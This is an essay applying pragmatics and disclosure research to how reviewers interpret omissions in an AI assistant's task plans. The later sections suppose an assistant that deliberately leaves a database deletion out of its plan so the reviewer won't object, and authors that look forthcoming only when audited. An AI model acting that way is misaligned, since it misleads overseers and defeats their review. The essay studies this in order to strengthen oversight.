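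When students had read only one story based on a script, they recalled an average of 3.03 actions from the story and 0.80 script actions it had not mentioned. The unstated actions made up 19% of everything they wrote. That share rose to 31% when they had read two stories based on the same script, such as a visit to a doctor and a visit to a dentist, and was 28% with three stories.

Someone who reviews migrations all week is much like the students who read several stories. If Monday's plan listed a backup, she may remember on Friday that Thursday's plan did too. Her memory will probably be right more often than wrong, since even the students who read two stories recalled nearly twice as many stated actions as unstated ones. But the experiment tested recall after a delay, so readers may add the missing steps only once their memory of the text has faded, rather than while reading.

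People remember unusual steps differently from routine ones. Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, tested the hypothesis that people store a pointer to the general script plus a tag for each action that is not typical of it. If so, a reviewer would remember a plan as "a migration, with sample rows going to an outside service", but would be much less sure whether it had mentioned row counts. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* describes people recalling or falsely recognising highly typical actions that a text never stated.

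### What happens when an obvious step gets its own line

Listing routine steps that readers would supply themselves can change what those readers believe, as Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) found in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*.

The study used 24 short stories about familiar activities. In one, John comes home with groceries and talks to his roommate Susan about his trip. Susan then tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Participants marked how often they thought John usually pays, on a scale from "never" (0) to "always" (100). Other participants answered the same question without seeing Susan's remark. The three experiments had 700 participants each and differed only in how the speaker introduced the obvious fact.

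| Form of the remark | Average rating without the remark | Average rating with it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |

Readers apparently reasoned that Susan would not bother to mention the payment unless John sometimes left without paying. Two controls support that explanation. When the story had already explained that John was broke and didn't usually pay, the exclamation lowered the rating only from 48.0 to 45.7. When Susan said that John had bought apples, which shoppers may or may not do, ratings of how often he buys apples did not fall. Across the stories, the more routine an activity was, the more its rating tended to drop when someone mentioned it.

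The ratings are indirect evidence. *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* notes that the earlier studies never asked people what they had inferred. Some may have just thought that Susan was odd. Kravtchenko and Demberg point out that people often put up with redundancy in other settings. For example, speakers say "the red cup" when there is only one cup on the table, and the extra word can help a listener find it.

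For a plan, the difference between the last row and the other two matters most. A flat line such as "Open a connection to the new server" might make a reviewer only slightly more suspicious of the connection, while "Note: this will open a connection!" might worry her a good deal. But a numbered step in a plan is clearly not a stray thought, so even a flat line may look deliberate enough to have the larger effect. The experiments used gossip between roommates, so they can't show which effect a flat line in a plan would have.

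### One model for both inferences

The Rational Speech Act model combines the two inferences in a single calculation. In the model, a listener uses Bayes' rule to reason about a speaker, who weighs how informative a message is against the effort of producing it. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) sets out the baseline version and shows that it has a surprising consequence.

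The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who believes whatever the message *u* literally means and otherwise keeps her prior probabilities P for the possible situations *w*:

L₀(*w* | *u*) = P(*w*) / P(*u* is true), if *u* is true in *w*, and 0 otherwise

The speaker gives each message a utility, which rises with the probability that L₀ assigns to the true situation and falls with the message's cost, c(*u*):

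U(*u*, *w*) = log L₀(*w* | *u*) − c(*u*)

She chooses messages with higher utility more often. How much more often depends on her rationality, λ:

S₁(*u* | *w*) = exp(λU(*u*, *w*)) / Σ exp(λU(*u*′, *w*)), summing over all messages *u*′

Finally, the pragmatic listener, L₁, works back from the message to the situation:

L₁(*w* | *u*) = P(*w*) S₁(*u* | *w*) / Σ P(*w*′) S₁(*u* | *w*′), summing over all situations *w*′

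Suppose a plan has a step A that will certainly happen and a step B that may or may not. The author can write "A", "A and B" or "A and not B". In this illustration, λ is 1 and the three messages have penalties of 0, 1 and 2. None of these figures comes from data about plans. The reviewer starts out 90% sure that B will happen, and the author knows this.

1. If B will happen, "A" gets a weight of 0.9, which is the probability that the literal listener gives to B. "A and B" leaves no doubt, but its cost reduces its weight to e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The author therefore writes just "A" with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.37) ≈ 0.71.
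2. If B will not happen, "A" gets a weight of only 0.1, and "A and not B" gets e⁻², or about 0.14. The author writes just "A" with probability of about 0.42.
3. The reviewer reads "A". By Bayes' rule, the probability of B is now (0.9 × 0.71) / (0.9 × 0.71 + 0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 0.94.

Repeating the calculation for other starting points gives these illustrative results:

| Probability of B before reading | Chance of just "A" if B will happen | Chance of just "A" if B won't happen | Probability of B after reading "A" |
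|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

In the bottom row, B was unlikely to begin with, and an author who intended it would usually have mentioned it, so silence makes it even less likely. In the top row, B was expected, and an author who was going to skip it would have been inclined to warn the reader, so silence makes it *more* likely. Cremers and colleagues call this an anti-exhaustive reading. It arises when the log of the odds on B exceeds the extra cost of "A and not B" over "A and B". With the costs used here, that means a prior probability above about 0.73.

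So the baseline model doesn't need a ranking of principles, because whether omitting a step counts for or against it depends on how likely the step already was. If that were how people read, leaving a backup out of the database plan should make a reviewer who expects one even more confident that it will happen.

### Sandwiches and soup

Cremers and colleagues tested the prediction with lunch orders. Alex could buy a sandwich alone, or a sandwich and soup together at a discount. The price of the deal varied from $12, which made the soup free, to $19, which saved her only $1. Participants first estimated how likely Alex was to also buy the soup if she bought the sandwich. Some then learned that Alex, when asked what she had ordered, had answered "The sandwich", and estimated again. In a separate survey, people learned what Alex had ordered and typed what they thought she would answer.

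Silence about the soup didn't make people more confident that she had bought it. Only 15 of 147 second estimates were higher than the first, and most of those were probably mistakes, since they tended to come from people who had thought the soup unlikely, while the model predicts a rise among people who had thought it likely. Expectations still mattered, since a first estimate ten points higher went with a second estimate about five points higher on average.

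All 72 writers who knew that Alex had bought both items mentioned both, so none left out the soup because everyone would expect it. When she had bought only the sandwich, writers who had expected soup were more likely to say so explicitly, for example by writing "just the sandwich". The effect was small (p = 0.026), but it agrees with the baseline model, in which authors tend to flag the absence of an expected item.

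The two surveys don't fit together well. If nobody who buys both answers "the sandwich", a perfectly informed reader of that answer should rule out the soup, however cheap the deal, but participants did not rule it out completely.

Cremers and colleagues compared the baseline with eight variants. In the "wonky world" model, which Judith Degen, Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman proposed in 2015, the listener may decide that the speaker isn't assuming the usual background. Normally, either all the marbles thrown into a pool would sink or none would, so someone who hears that *some* sank may conclude that the marbles are strange. In the lunch order, a short answer when soup seemed certain suggests that the speaker wasn't taking soup for granted, so the listener relies less on her own expectation.

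A different amendment, based on earlier work by Spector, adds the silent "only" from the grammatical account of exhaustive readings. "A" can then mean either "A" or "only A", and the speaker doesn't know which meaning the listener will choose. If B is true and relevant to the question, she avoids saying "A" because "only A" would be false. A listener who hears "A" can conclude that B is false or that the speaker considers it irrelevant, so leaving B out can never raise the probability of B.

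The researchers compared the models' fit using AIC, which penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. The baseline scored 659, and the wonky-world model and the better version of Spector's model both scored 492. But the wonky-world model did so by treating "A and B" as taking no extra effort to write, although participants' "A and B" messages were as long as their "A and not B" messages, at about 36 characters. When the researchers assumed equal effort for both messages, Spector's model scored 514, the wonky-world model 591 and the baseline 674.

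They take this as support for the silent "only". It does count against a theory that relies only on how informative a message is and how much effort it takes to produce, but it counts less against Geurts, who can restrict the alternatives that hearers consider. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that even the baseline avoids anti-exhaustive readings if "A and not B" is not a possible message. They reply that people wrote such messages about as often as plain "A", so leaving them out of a theory needs a reason.

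Soup is a separate item that anyone asked for the whole order would name. A network connection is part of copying tables to another machine, and hardly anyone would list it separately when asked "What will you do?" This is probably why leaving out soup suggests that it wasn't ordered, while leaving out the connection doesn't suggest that it won't be made. A backup is more like the soup. The reviewer may have good reason to expect one, because her company always makes them, but its absence from the plan should, if anything, make her less confident.

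### Routine for the author, surprising for the reviewer

This assumes that a plan's writer and reader agree on what is routine. Kravtchenko and Demberg had to choose activities whose routine steps people would probably agree on, because otherwise they could not have called any remark redundant. The writer and reader of a plan often don't have that agreement.

A plan might include the line "Install the reporting package on the new server". Package managers commonly download the package, and any other packages it needs, from a public registry. Some also run scripts supplied with the package, and those scripts can contact other servers. An author who installs packages every day may take "install" to include all of this, but a reviewer responsible for customer data may picture installing from a file already on the company's disk.

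The table's illustrative figures show how far apart this can leave the author and the reviewer. A is the installation and B is the contact with outside servers. The author thinks everyone gives B a probability of 0.9, and under the baseline model it expects the reviewer to end up at 0.94. But she starts at 0.1, and if she assumes the author sees things as she does, she ends up at 0.03. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and the author doesn't know that it needs to tell her about B.

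Now suppose she realises that the author considers such contact routine. She should then use the top row's chances of getting just "A", 0.71 and 0.42, while keeping her own prior of 0.1. This gives (0.1 × 0.71) / (0.1 × 0.71 + 0.9 × 0.42), or about 0.16. The silence, which nearly ruled out the contact before, is now weak evidence for it. Cremers and colleagues describe a similar variant of the wonky-world model, in which the listener keeps her own beliefs but allows that the speaker assumes something else. The variant fitted the lunch data less well than the original, so the 0.16 follows from her assumptions but is not a forecast of what reviewers will think.

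A reviewer can protect herself by checking whether she knows how a listed step works. If she couldn't describe what happens during an installation, she can't tell which unlisted steps are normal parts of it, and she should ask what it involves. An author deciding whether to leave out a step should ask whether this particular reviewer would have predicted it, since how often the author performs the step is a poor guide to what the reviewer expects. Both suggestions are inferences from the experiments and models above and haven't been tested on plans.

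### Why harmful steps need a line even when they are routine

In the Rational Speech Act model, the speaker's utility depends on the listener's accuracy and the cost of the message, but not on the harm a misunderstanding could do. If B will happen, saying only "A" has the higher utility whenever −log P(B) is smaller than the cost of adding B, where P(B) is the probability the reader gives to B. With a cost of 1, this is true of any step the reader gives a probability above about 0.37. An author who followed this rule could leave out the deletion of a database even if the reader thought the database would probably survive.

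A better rule is to multiply the chance that omitting a step will mislead the reviewer by the loss if it does, then compare the result with the effort of adding a line. Suppose one reviewer in fifty would not expect the deletion and would have stopped it if the plan had mentioned it, and that losing the database would lead to 300 hours of extra work. Omitting the deletion from the plan then loses an average of six hours per plan, while reading the line takes a few seconds. Leaving the network connection out of the plan usually loses almost nothing, so it doesn't need a line. These numbers are invented, but the gap is so wide that even large changes to them would not change the answer.

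A plan may need to mention the deletion even if the reviewer expects it. She may still object to it, for example because she has a reason to keep the old copy this time. She will also have assumed the usual kind of deletion, perhaps one that happens a month later with a backup in place, whereas the assistant intends to delete the database the same day without one. She couldn't know that from her experience with migrations, but she would learn it from the line "Delete the old database immediately after the tests; no backup exists."

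The line may make the deletion look less routine than it is, as the remark about the cashier did. Extra attention to a harmful step does little damage. An author who wants to avoid a false alarm can use neutral wording and add "as in every migration", although no experiment described here tested whether such a phrase helps.

Listing one routine step can also change how readers interpret the omission of others. In a pilot study, Bower, Black and Turner found that people were less likely to falsely recognise an unstated action when the story had mentioned two other actions from the same part of the script than when it had mentioned one. They had expected the opposite. If plans work similarly, more detail makes readers less likely to assume unstated steps. A reviewer who sees the deletion spelled out may be more confident that no customer rows will leave the company, so an author who lists one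 harmful routine step should list the others too.

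## Check whether the author knew enough for silence to mean no

In the examples so far, the assistant has known what would happen to the old database, even when its plan didn't mention it. Now suppose the old server runs a scheduled job that deletes any database no application has used for a day, and the assistant has never looked at the server's scheduled jobs. A day after the assistant points the application at the new server, the job will delete the old database. The assistant left the deletion out of its plan because it didn't know about the job, so more honesty or more careful wording would not have helped.

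### From "does not believe" to "believes not"

A plan that doesn't mention a deletion can show that the assistant doesn't expect one, but the assistant may still have no opinion about whether one will happen. Degano and colleagues, who study sentences with "or", call a speaker ignorant about something if he believes neither that it is true nor that it is false. Only the competence assumption rules out this kind of ignorance.

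Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, set out the same reasoning in terms of what the speaker knows rather than believes. Nobody can know something false, so if the assistant knows there will be no deletion, the database will survive. Competence is therefore a lot to assume, because the assistant must have checked whether anything will be deleted and got the answer right, which an assistant that never opened the scheduled jobs has not done.

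A plan that doesn't mention a deletion is better evidence that none will happen if the author probably inspected the server's jobs. Suppose that one old server in ten has a job that would delete the database, and that an author who inspects the jobs always finds it and lists it. If *p* is the risk before the reviewer reads the plan and *c* is the chance that the author inspected the jobs, the risk after reading a plan that doesn't mention a deletion is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). The risk falls from 10% to zero if the author certainly inspected the jobs, falls to about 5% if there was an even chance, and stays at 10% if the author certainly didn't.

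### Do hearers check what the speaker knows?

Pragmatic theories generally hold that implicatures depend on a cooperative and knowledgeable speaker (Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous, 2025, *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*). Several experiments have tested whether hearers take the speaker's knowledge into account.

Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, varied how much a speaker knew. In one version of a text, the speaker had meticulously compiled an investment report, and in the other he had only skimmed it. Both versions then said that some of the real estate investments lost money and that "the rest" were successful. People read "the rest" faster after "compiled", presumably because they had already concluded that some investments had not lost money. When the text stated this outright, the speaker's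 knowledge made no difference.

In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) told 50 people stories about a speaker who had inspected some or all of three objects. In one, Laura's company almost always receives letters with checks inside, and three letters have arrived. She says on the phone how many she has looked at and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks. They bet much more on two than on three when the speaker had looked at all three objects, but not significantly more when she had looked at only one or two.

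The Rational Speech Act model predicts this pattern once it includes what the speaker has seen. In a simple version, Laura can say "none", "some" or "all", λ is 1, and zero, one, two and three checks are equally likely initially. If she has opened all three letters and found three checks, the literal listener gives three checks a probability of 1 after "all" and 1/3 after "some", so she says "some" only a quarter of the time. If she has opened just one letter, she can't risk saying "all", so she says "some" whenever that letter has a check in it.

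| Letters opened | Chance of "some" with one check | With two checks | With three checks | Probability of three checks after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.50 |

The probability of three checks is 0.25 before Laura speaks. It falls if she says "some" when she is fully informed, but rises if she says it after opening only one letter, because the listener then learns only that this letter had a check in it.

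A second experiment with 50 people used numbers. When the speaker had inspected two of the three objects and said that one had the property, participants bet more on exactly one object having it than on all three, but not more on one than on two. They seem to have ruled out the other object she had inspected and left open the one she hadn't. A reviewer could treat a half-inspected server the same way.

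Breheny, Ferguson and Katsos (2013), in *Taking the Epistemic Step*, tested the inference "and nothing else", which is closer to what a reviewer draws from a list of steps. Forty participants watched videos in which someone put, for example, a spoon into box A, a spoon into box B and then a fork into box A. A partner secretly working for the researchers then described the video from a script. After hearing "The woman put a spoon into", a participant who took the description as complete could guess that "box B" would come next, because box A also received a fork. The researchers tracked participants' eyes to see whether they looked at box B before the partner named it.

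In other trials, a screen blocked the partner's view before the fork moved. The partner couldn't have mentioned the fork, so the hearer could infer nothing from its absence from the description. *Perspective-taking in deriving implicatures* (Katsos, Gonzales de Linares and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants looked ahead to the right box when the partner had seen everything, but not when the partner had missed the fork, even though the participants themselves had seen where it went.

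Goodman and Stuhlmüller point out that these results favour the reasoning account over the grammatical one. But Evcen and colleagues show how defenders of the silent "only" could adjust their account, by letting "only" exclude just those alternatives that the speaker knows to be true or false.

### Why reviewers may still assume too much

In the eye-tracking experiment, the partner's ignorance was more obvious than an author's usually is to a reviewer. Participants had practised both roles, and afterwards all of them gave the highest possible rating to the statement that their partner couldn't see the video when the screen was covered.

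Some people still think a speaker has full knowledge after she says she has seen only part of the evidence. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller's speaker said she had looked at two of the three objects, participants still bet an average of $34.80 out of $100 that she knew exactly how many had the property. The main analysis excluded participants who weren't fairly confident that a partly informed speaker lacked full knowledge, so its results apply to people who accepted that she didn't know.

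Distraction may make the problem worse. In *Competence by default* (Bale, Noguchi and colleagues, 2025), 60 people interpreted statements with "some" from a speaker who had looked in all sections of a box or only some of them. Half of the participants had to memorise a pattern of dots at the same time.

| What the speaker had seen | "Not all" inferred without the memory task | With the memory task |
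|---|---|---|
| All sections | 65.6% | 56.7% |
| Some sections | 10.0% | 23.3% |

The fall in the top row could be chance, but the memory task affected the two rows differently. That fits the idea that people assume competence by default and need some effort to stop doing so. If so, a reviewer with many plans to approve in little time is more likely to take a missing step as one that won't happen, even when the author never looked into it.

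A reviewer's own knowledge can also get in the way. Katsos and colleagues found that hearers' private knowledge sometimes influences the implicatures they draw. In two eye-tracking experiments on phrases such as "the small candle", Barr, Sirniö and colleagues found that pragmatic inference was disrupted when the hearer's view conflicted with the speaker's (*Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, 2025). A reviewer who knows every scheduled job on the old server might therefore forget that the assistant doesn't.

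### "If the tests fail, I will roll back"

Suppose the assistant adds this sentence to its plan. Taken literally, it leaves open what the assistant will do if the tests pass but the new server is very slow. Many readers will still take "if the tests fail" to mean "only if the tests fail", a strengthening that linguists call *conditional perfection*.

Linguists have disagreed about which alternative a hearer rejects when told "if the tests fail, I will roll back". Atlas and Levinson proposed "if and only if the tests fail", but rejecting that would mean that the assistant might roll back for other reasons too, which is the opposite of what people conclude. Horn proposed "I will roll back whatever happens", but rejecting that implies only that there is some outcome after which the assistant won't roll back. Kai von Fintel proposed that hearers reject other conditions one by one, such as "if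 the server is slow, I will roll back". The stated condition then works like a one-item list of steps, so the inference should depend on the question being answered and on what the speaker knows.

Evcen and colleagues tested both. In their videos, a woman called Mary presses coloured buttons, each of which plays an animal sound that only she can hear. Someone asks her a question, and she replies, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants then say whether the orange button plays a dog barking too. Those who answer "no" heard "only if", and those who answer "can't tell" took her literally. The first three rows come from an experiment with 98 people and the last two from one with 72. The percentages exclude the few people who answered "yes".

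| Question to Mary | Buttons she had tried | "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| "What will happen if I press the blue button?" | All three | 22% |
| "What will happen if I press the buttons?" | All three | 29% |
| "Which of these buttons will play a dog sound?" | All three | 65% |
| "Which of these buttons will play a dog sound?" | All three | 72% |
| "Which of these buttons will play a dog sound?" | Two, but not the orange one | 21% |

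Horn's alternative can't explain the high figures, since it implies only that at least one other button doesn't bark. The effect of the question is less certain than it looks in the table, because Fabrizio Cariani and Lance Rips found no such effect in seven earlier experiments. Evcen and colleagues suggest that those experiments were harder for participants, who had to judge what followed from a sentence rather than guess a fact about the world. No earlier study had tested the effect of speaker knowledge on conditionals.

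If the reviewer asks "What would make you roll back?" and the assistant replies "If the tests fail, I will roll back", she has some reason to hear "only if". If she had asked "What will you do if the tests fail?", the same reply would tell her little about other problems. The assistant has an advantage over Mary because it decides when to roll back and doesn't need to discover the rule. But Mary's case involved only three buttons, and a migration can go wrong in many more ways. The assistant may have no policy on slowness because it hasn't thought about it. The reviewer should ask about each of the other failures she cares about.

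### What an author can know before starting

The speakers in these experiments described things that already existed, while a plan is about the future. An author can know what it intends to do without inspecting anything, but it has to know the system to predict what its actions will cause. It usually knows some parts of the system better than others.

| The author's position | Example | What its silence tells the reviewer |
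|---|---|---|
| It has inspected the part | It read every scheduled job on the old server and mentions no deletion | No existing job will delete the database, unless someone changes the jobs |
| It has not inspected the part | It never opened the scheduled jobs | Nothing |
| It cannot know yet | The row counts may differ after the copy, and the repair depends on which rows are missing | Nothing about the repair |

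When the author hasn't inspected something, the reviewer can ask the author to inspect it. That won't help with the row counts, because nobody can know which rows are missing until the copy has run. She can instead ask for a rule, such as "if the counts differ, stop and send a revised plan". Without one, she may be approving a repair that nobody has chosen yet.

When a plan uses a tool, its author can easily think they have checked parts that they haven't. Suppose the assistant copies the tables with a migration tool that deletes the originals after a successful copy and sends a usage report to the tool's maker. The assistant knows that the command copies tables, and its list of its own actions may be complete, but it doesn't know about the deletion or the report. Reading the documentation would help, though documentation can leave things out. A trial run on a test database shows only what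 the tool does under those conditions. Even reading the source code may not be enough, because the tool may call a remote service whose code the assistant can't read.

Sometimes limiting the tool is easier than understanding it. If the tool connects to the old database through a read-only account, it can't delete anything through that account, whatever the assistant knows. Blocking outside connections would stop it from sending the usage report. The reviewer can then rely on these restrictions instead of the assistant's silence.

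### What the reviewer should ask

This procedure follows from the experiments above, but nobody in them was reviewing a plan.

1. Ask what the author inspected, how and when. "I checked the scheduled jobs" could mean reading each script or glancing at a list of names, and last month's check won't cover a job that someone added yesterday.
2. Ask the author to mark each unknown beside the step it affects, for example "Point the application at the new server (I have not checked whether any job depends on the old connection)".
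3. Treat silence about anything uninspected as no information. The reviewer should go back to what she thought before reading the plan, which may be that old servers often have cleanup jobs.

Readers can also mistake a list of unknowns for a complete one. If the assistant marks two, the reviewer may assume that it knows about everything else. An author can also miss part of the system entirely and so not know to mark it. It is safer to ask for a list of what the author has inspected and treat everything else as unknown.

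The procedure depends on the author reporting its own gaps, and the experiments don't show how reliably an AI author does so. Laura was a character in a story, Mary appeared in videos, and the partner who described the spoons read from a script. The reviewer can compare the AI's list of inspected parts with a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. She can also test the AI beforehand by asking it to plan work on a system with some parts hidden, then counting how many of those parts it marks as unknown.

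## Decide how much to trust an author who may want to hide something

Now suppose the assistant has read every scheduled job on the old server. It knows one will delete the old database, but leaves this out of its plan because it expects the reviewer to object. Porrini and colleagues name three ingredients in the standard derivation of an implicature: the speaker's cooperation, the speaker's knowledge, and relevance. Here the assistant has the knowledge and the deletion is relevant, but the assistant isn't cooperating. The reviewer can't tell this from the plan, because a cooperative author with no deletion to report would have written the same four lines.

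### Understanding a plan without believing it

Grice's theory doesn't directly predict how hearers interpret uncooperative speakers. Hearers might stop drawing implicatures from what such a speaker says, or they might still work out what the speaker is trying to convey and then decide whether to believe it.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that understanding a message and accepting it are separate processes, although the same utterance sets off both. They use *epistemic vigilance* to mean the checks people make to guard against misinformation, including checks on the source's competence and honesty. In one of their examples, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy had thought that Joan was a badly paid junior academic. The most believable reading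 of the reply is that Joan has some money, which is true of almost everyone. But that would not answer his objection, so he takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, even though he may doubt that this is true.

The reviewer is in Andy's position. She takes the four steps to mean that the old database will survive. Even if the assistant is misleading her, she has understood the plan correctly, because the assistant wrote it to give her that impression. She still has to decide whether to believe it.

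Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. Daniel Gilbert's group showed people statements about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer accepted them automatically. The survival of a database matters too, but a reviewer with forty plans to approve in a morning may not care enough about each one to doubt it.

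Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them while casually watching where everybody is going. Vigilance can vary with the topic. You might trust someone's opinion of Japanese prints, but trust it less when they are selling you one. An assistant may report row counts accurately and still be a poor source on a step it needs permission to take.

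Such fine adjustments take effort, and people often fall back on a general impression. Sperber and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did. They also report that even trained observers are bad at detecting lies from behaviour. A written plan gives the reviewer less to judge by than a face does, and a tidy layout may impress her without good reason.

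### Experiments with uncooperative speakers

In *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts*, Pouscoulous and Dulcinati gave 425 people one short story each. In one story, you are about to take an exam at work and ask a colleague who has just taken it whether you must answer all the open questions. She says that some of them must be answered. In the cooperative version, everyone gets a bonus if enough employees pass. In the uncooperative version, only one person can pass.

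The experiment detected no difference between the two versions in how likely people were to say that the colleague *meant* that they needn't answer all the questions. But those who read the uncooperative version were more likely to think that they might have to answer all of them anyway, and that she was trying to mislead them. So they seem to have understood the implicature without believing it, as Sperber and colleagues would predict.

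The same two researchers, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, got a less clear result from a card game. In *Quantity implicatures in a competitive game*, 140 people tried to pick the winning card out of two, using a description from another player, simulated by a computer. Some descriptions were literally true of both cards, but their implicature fitted only one. For instance, "Most of the objects are lamps" is literally true of a card that shows only lamps, but it suggests that some of the objects are not lamps.

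| The other player | Did people choose the card that fitted the implicature? |
|---|---|
| Wants you to win | More often than in either of the other conditions |
| Wants you to lose, but may not lie | More often than chance |
| Wants you to lose, and may lie | No more often than chance |

People may still have drawn implicatures in the bottom row, because someone who worked out what the opponent was suggesting and deliberately chose the other card would also pull the average towards chance.

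The middle row is closest to a plan whose author writes only true sentences but wants to hide something. Players trusted such an opponent's implicatures somewhat, but less than its literal statements. They trusted implicatures that depended on the particular cards less than those that depended on words such as "most". The conclusion that a database will survive because nobody listed its deletion also depends on the particular case. If reviewers behave like these players, they will trust that conclusion less than other implicatures once they know that the author is working against them. The players knew from the rules that they faced an opponent, but a reviewer usually has to guess.

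### What children do after catching an omission

People can also learn whom to doubt. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of omission*, had six- and seven-year-olds watch a puppet teacher demonstrate one function of a toy, which had no other functions for some children and three more for others. The demonstration was the same, but children rated the teacher lower when it left functions out. In a second experiment, six-year-olds then saw the teacher demonstrate one function of a new toy, and they explored it more widely if the teacher had left functions out before.

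After catching an author in an omission, a reviewer can follow the children's example and search that author's next plan more widely. But the children already knew everything the toy could do when they judged the teacher. A reviewer has comparable knowledge only after the work is done and somebody has told her what happened.

*Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) found that younger children, aged four and five, marked down the incomplete teacher only if they had already seen a teacher who showed everything. The researchers suggest that children this young struggle to think of what the teacher could have done instead. Adults reviewing an unfamiliar kind of work may have the same difficulty. If so, it would help to compare the new plan with a good one from an earlier migration. Neither study tested this.

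### When silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that even a selfish author may disclose everything if readers are suspicious enough.

Suppose the company's security team tests each migration tool and gives the assistant a signed report with a score from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe). All five scores are equally likely. The assistant can attach the report to its plan or leave it out, but it can't change the score. The reviewer will give the assistant more freedom if she thinks the tool is safer, so the assistant tries to make her estimate as high as possible.

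If every author left the report out, the reviewer would expect the average score of 3. An author with a 4 or a 5 would therefore do better by attaching it. Once she realises this, she will expect less of the authors who remain silent, and the reasoning repeats:

| Scores of authors who stay silent | What the reviewer expects from silence | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Authors with 4 or 5 |
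| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Authors with 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Authors with 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst authors have nothing to gain from disclosure, and the reviewer treats a missing report as a score of 1. This reverses the cooperative reading, in which a reviewer who follows Grice assumes that if a plan doesn't mention a deletion, there won't be one. A reviewer who follows Grossman and Milgrom assumes that an author who offers no proof that the database will survive has none.

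The argument needs several assumptions, and plans often break them:

- The reviewer can verify what the author discloses. She can check a signed report, but she can't check a sentence about what the assistant intends.
- Disclosure is free. If a test takes a week, an author with a safe tool may not bother.
- The author has the information, and the reviewer knows that it does. If the security team hasn't tested some tools, an author with a score of 1 can pass for one with no report. Honest ignorance gives dishonest authors somewhere to hide.
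- The reviewer knows what is missing. She can't be suspicious about sample rows leaving the company if the possibility never occurs to her.
- She knows which way the author would like to push her estimate.
- She draws the sceptical conclusion, and the author expects her to.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected receivers to be less sceptical withheld more.

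In the example above, suppose reviewers treat a missing report as a score of 2.5. Authors with a 1 or a 2 will then stay silent, so the true average of the unreported scores is 1.5. Reviewers will overrate these tools by a whole point. They may never find out, because a reviewer who approves a plan often gets no feedback. The missing database may go unnoticed until someone else needs it months later.

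It helps for a reviewer to ask for things she can check. If an assistant shows that it will connect to the old database through a read-only account, she doesn't have to rely on its promise not to delete the database. If such an account is easy to get and the assistant gives no reason for not using one, that omission deserves more suspicion than a missing line about deletion.

### What an omission is worth

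The more often this author lists the harmful steps it intends, the more it should reassure the reviewer when a plan doesn't mention one. The reviewer can use the same calculation as for an author who might not have inspected the server, but replace the chance of an inspection with *q*, the chance that the author would list a harmful step it intended.

In an invented example, 1,000 authors each write a migration plan, and 100 of them intend to delete the old database. The other 900 have no deletion to list.

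1. If authors list such a deletion 95% of the time, 5 of the 100 deletions go unlisted. The reviewer sees 905 plans with no deletion in them, and 5 of those end in one. Silence has cut the risk from 10% to about 0.6%.
2. If authors list it only 20% of the time, 80 deletions go unlisted. The risk after silence is 80 in 980, or about 8%.
3. If authors never list it, all 1,000 plans look the same and the risk stays at 10%.

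A reviewer rarely knows whether an author is forthcoming or secretive. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the author is forthcoming and lists deletions 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that the author is secretive and lists them only 20% of the time. Of the 1,000 plans, 900 then come from forthcoming authors, who leave out 4.5 deletions on average, and 100 come from secretive authors, who leave out 8. So of the 912.5 plans that list no deletion, 12.5 involve one anyway, a risk of about 1.4%.

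That is two and a half times the risk from an author she is sure of, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the one author in ten who is secretive. Training the forthcoming authors to be more thorough would not help much, because the risk would still be about 0.9% even if they never missed a deletion.

The calculation also makes the generous assumption that secretive authors intend harmful steps no more often than others do. If half of them intend to delete the database, they leave out 40 deletions instead of 8, and the risk of deletion when a plan doesn't mention it rises to about 5%.

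The reviewer could estimate *q* from past work by taking the harmful steps that an author is known to have carried out and counting how many its plans had listed. The estimate depends on how accurate that record is, and an author that behaves well when it expects an audit will look more forthcoming than it is.

### What is known about AI authors

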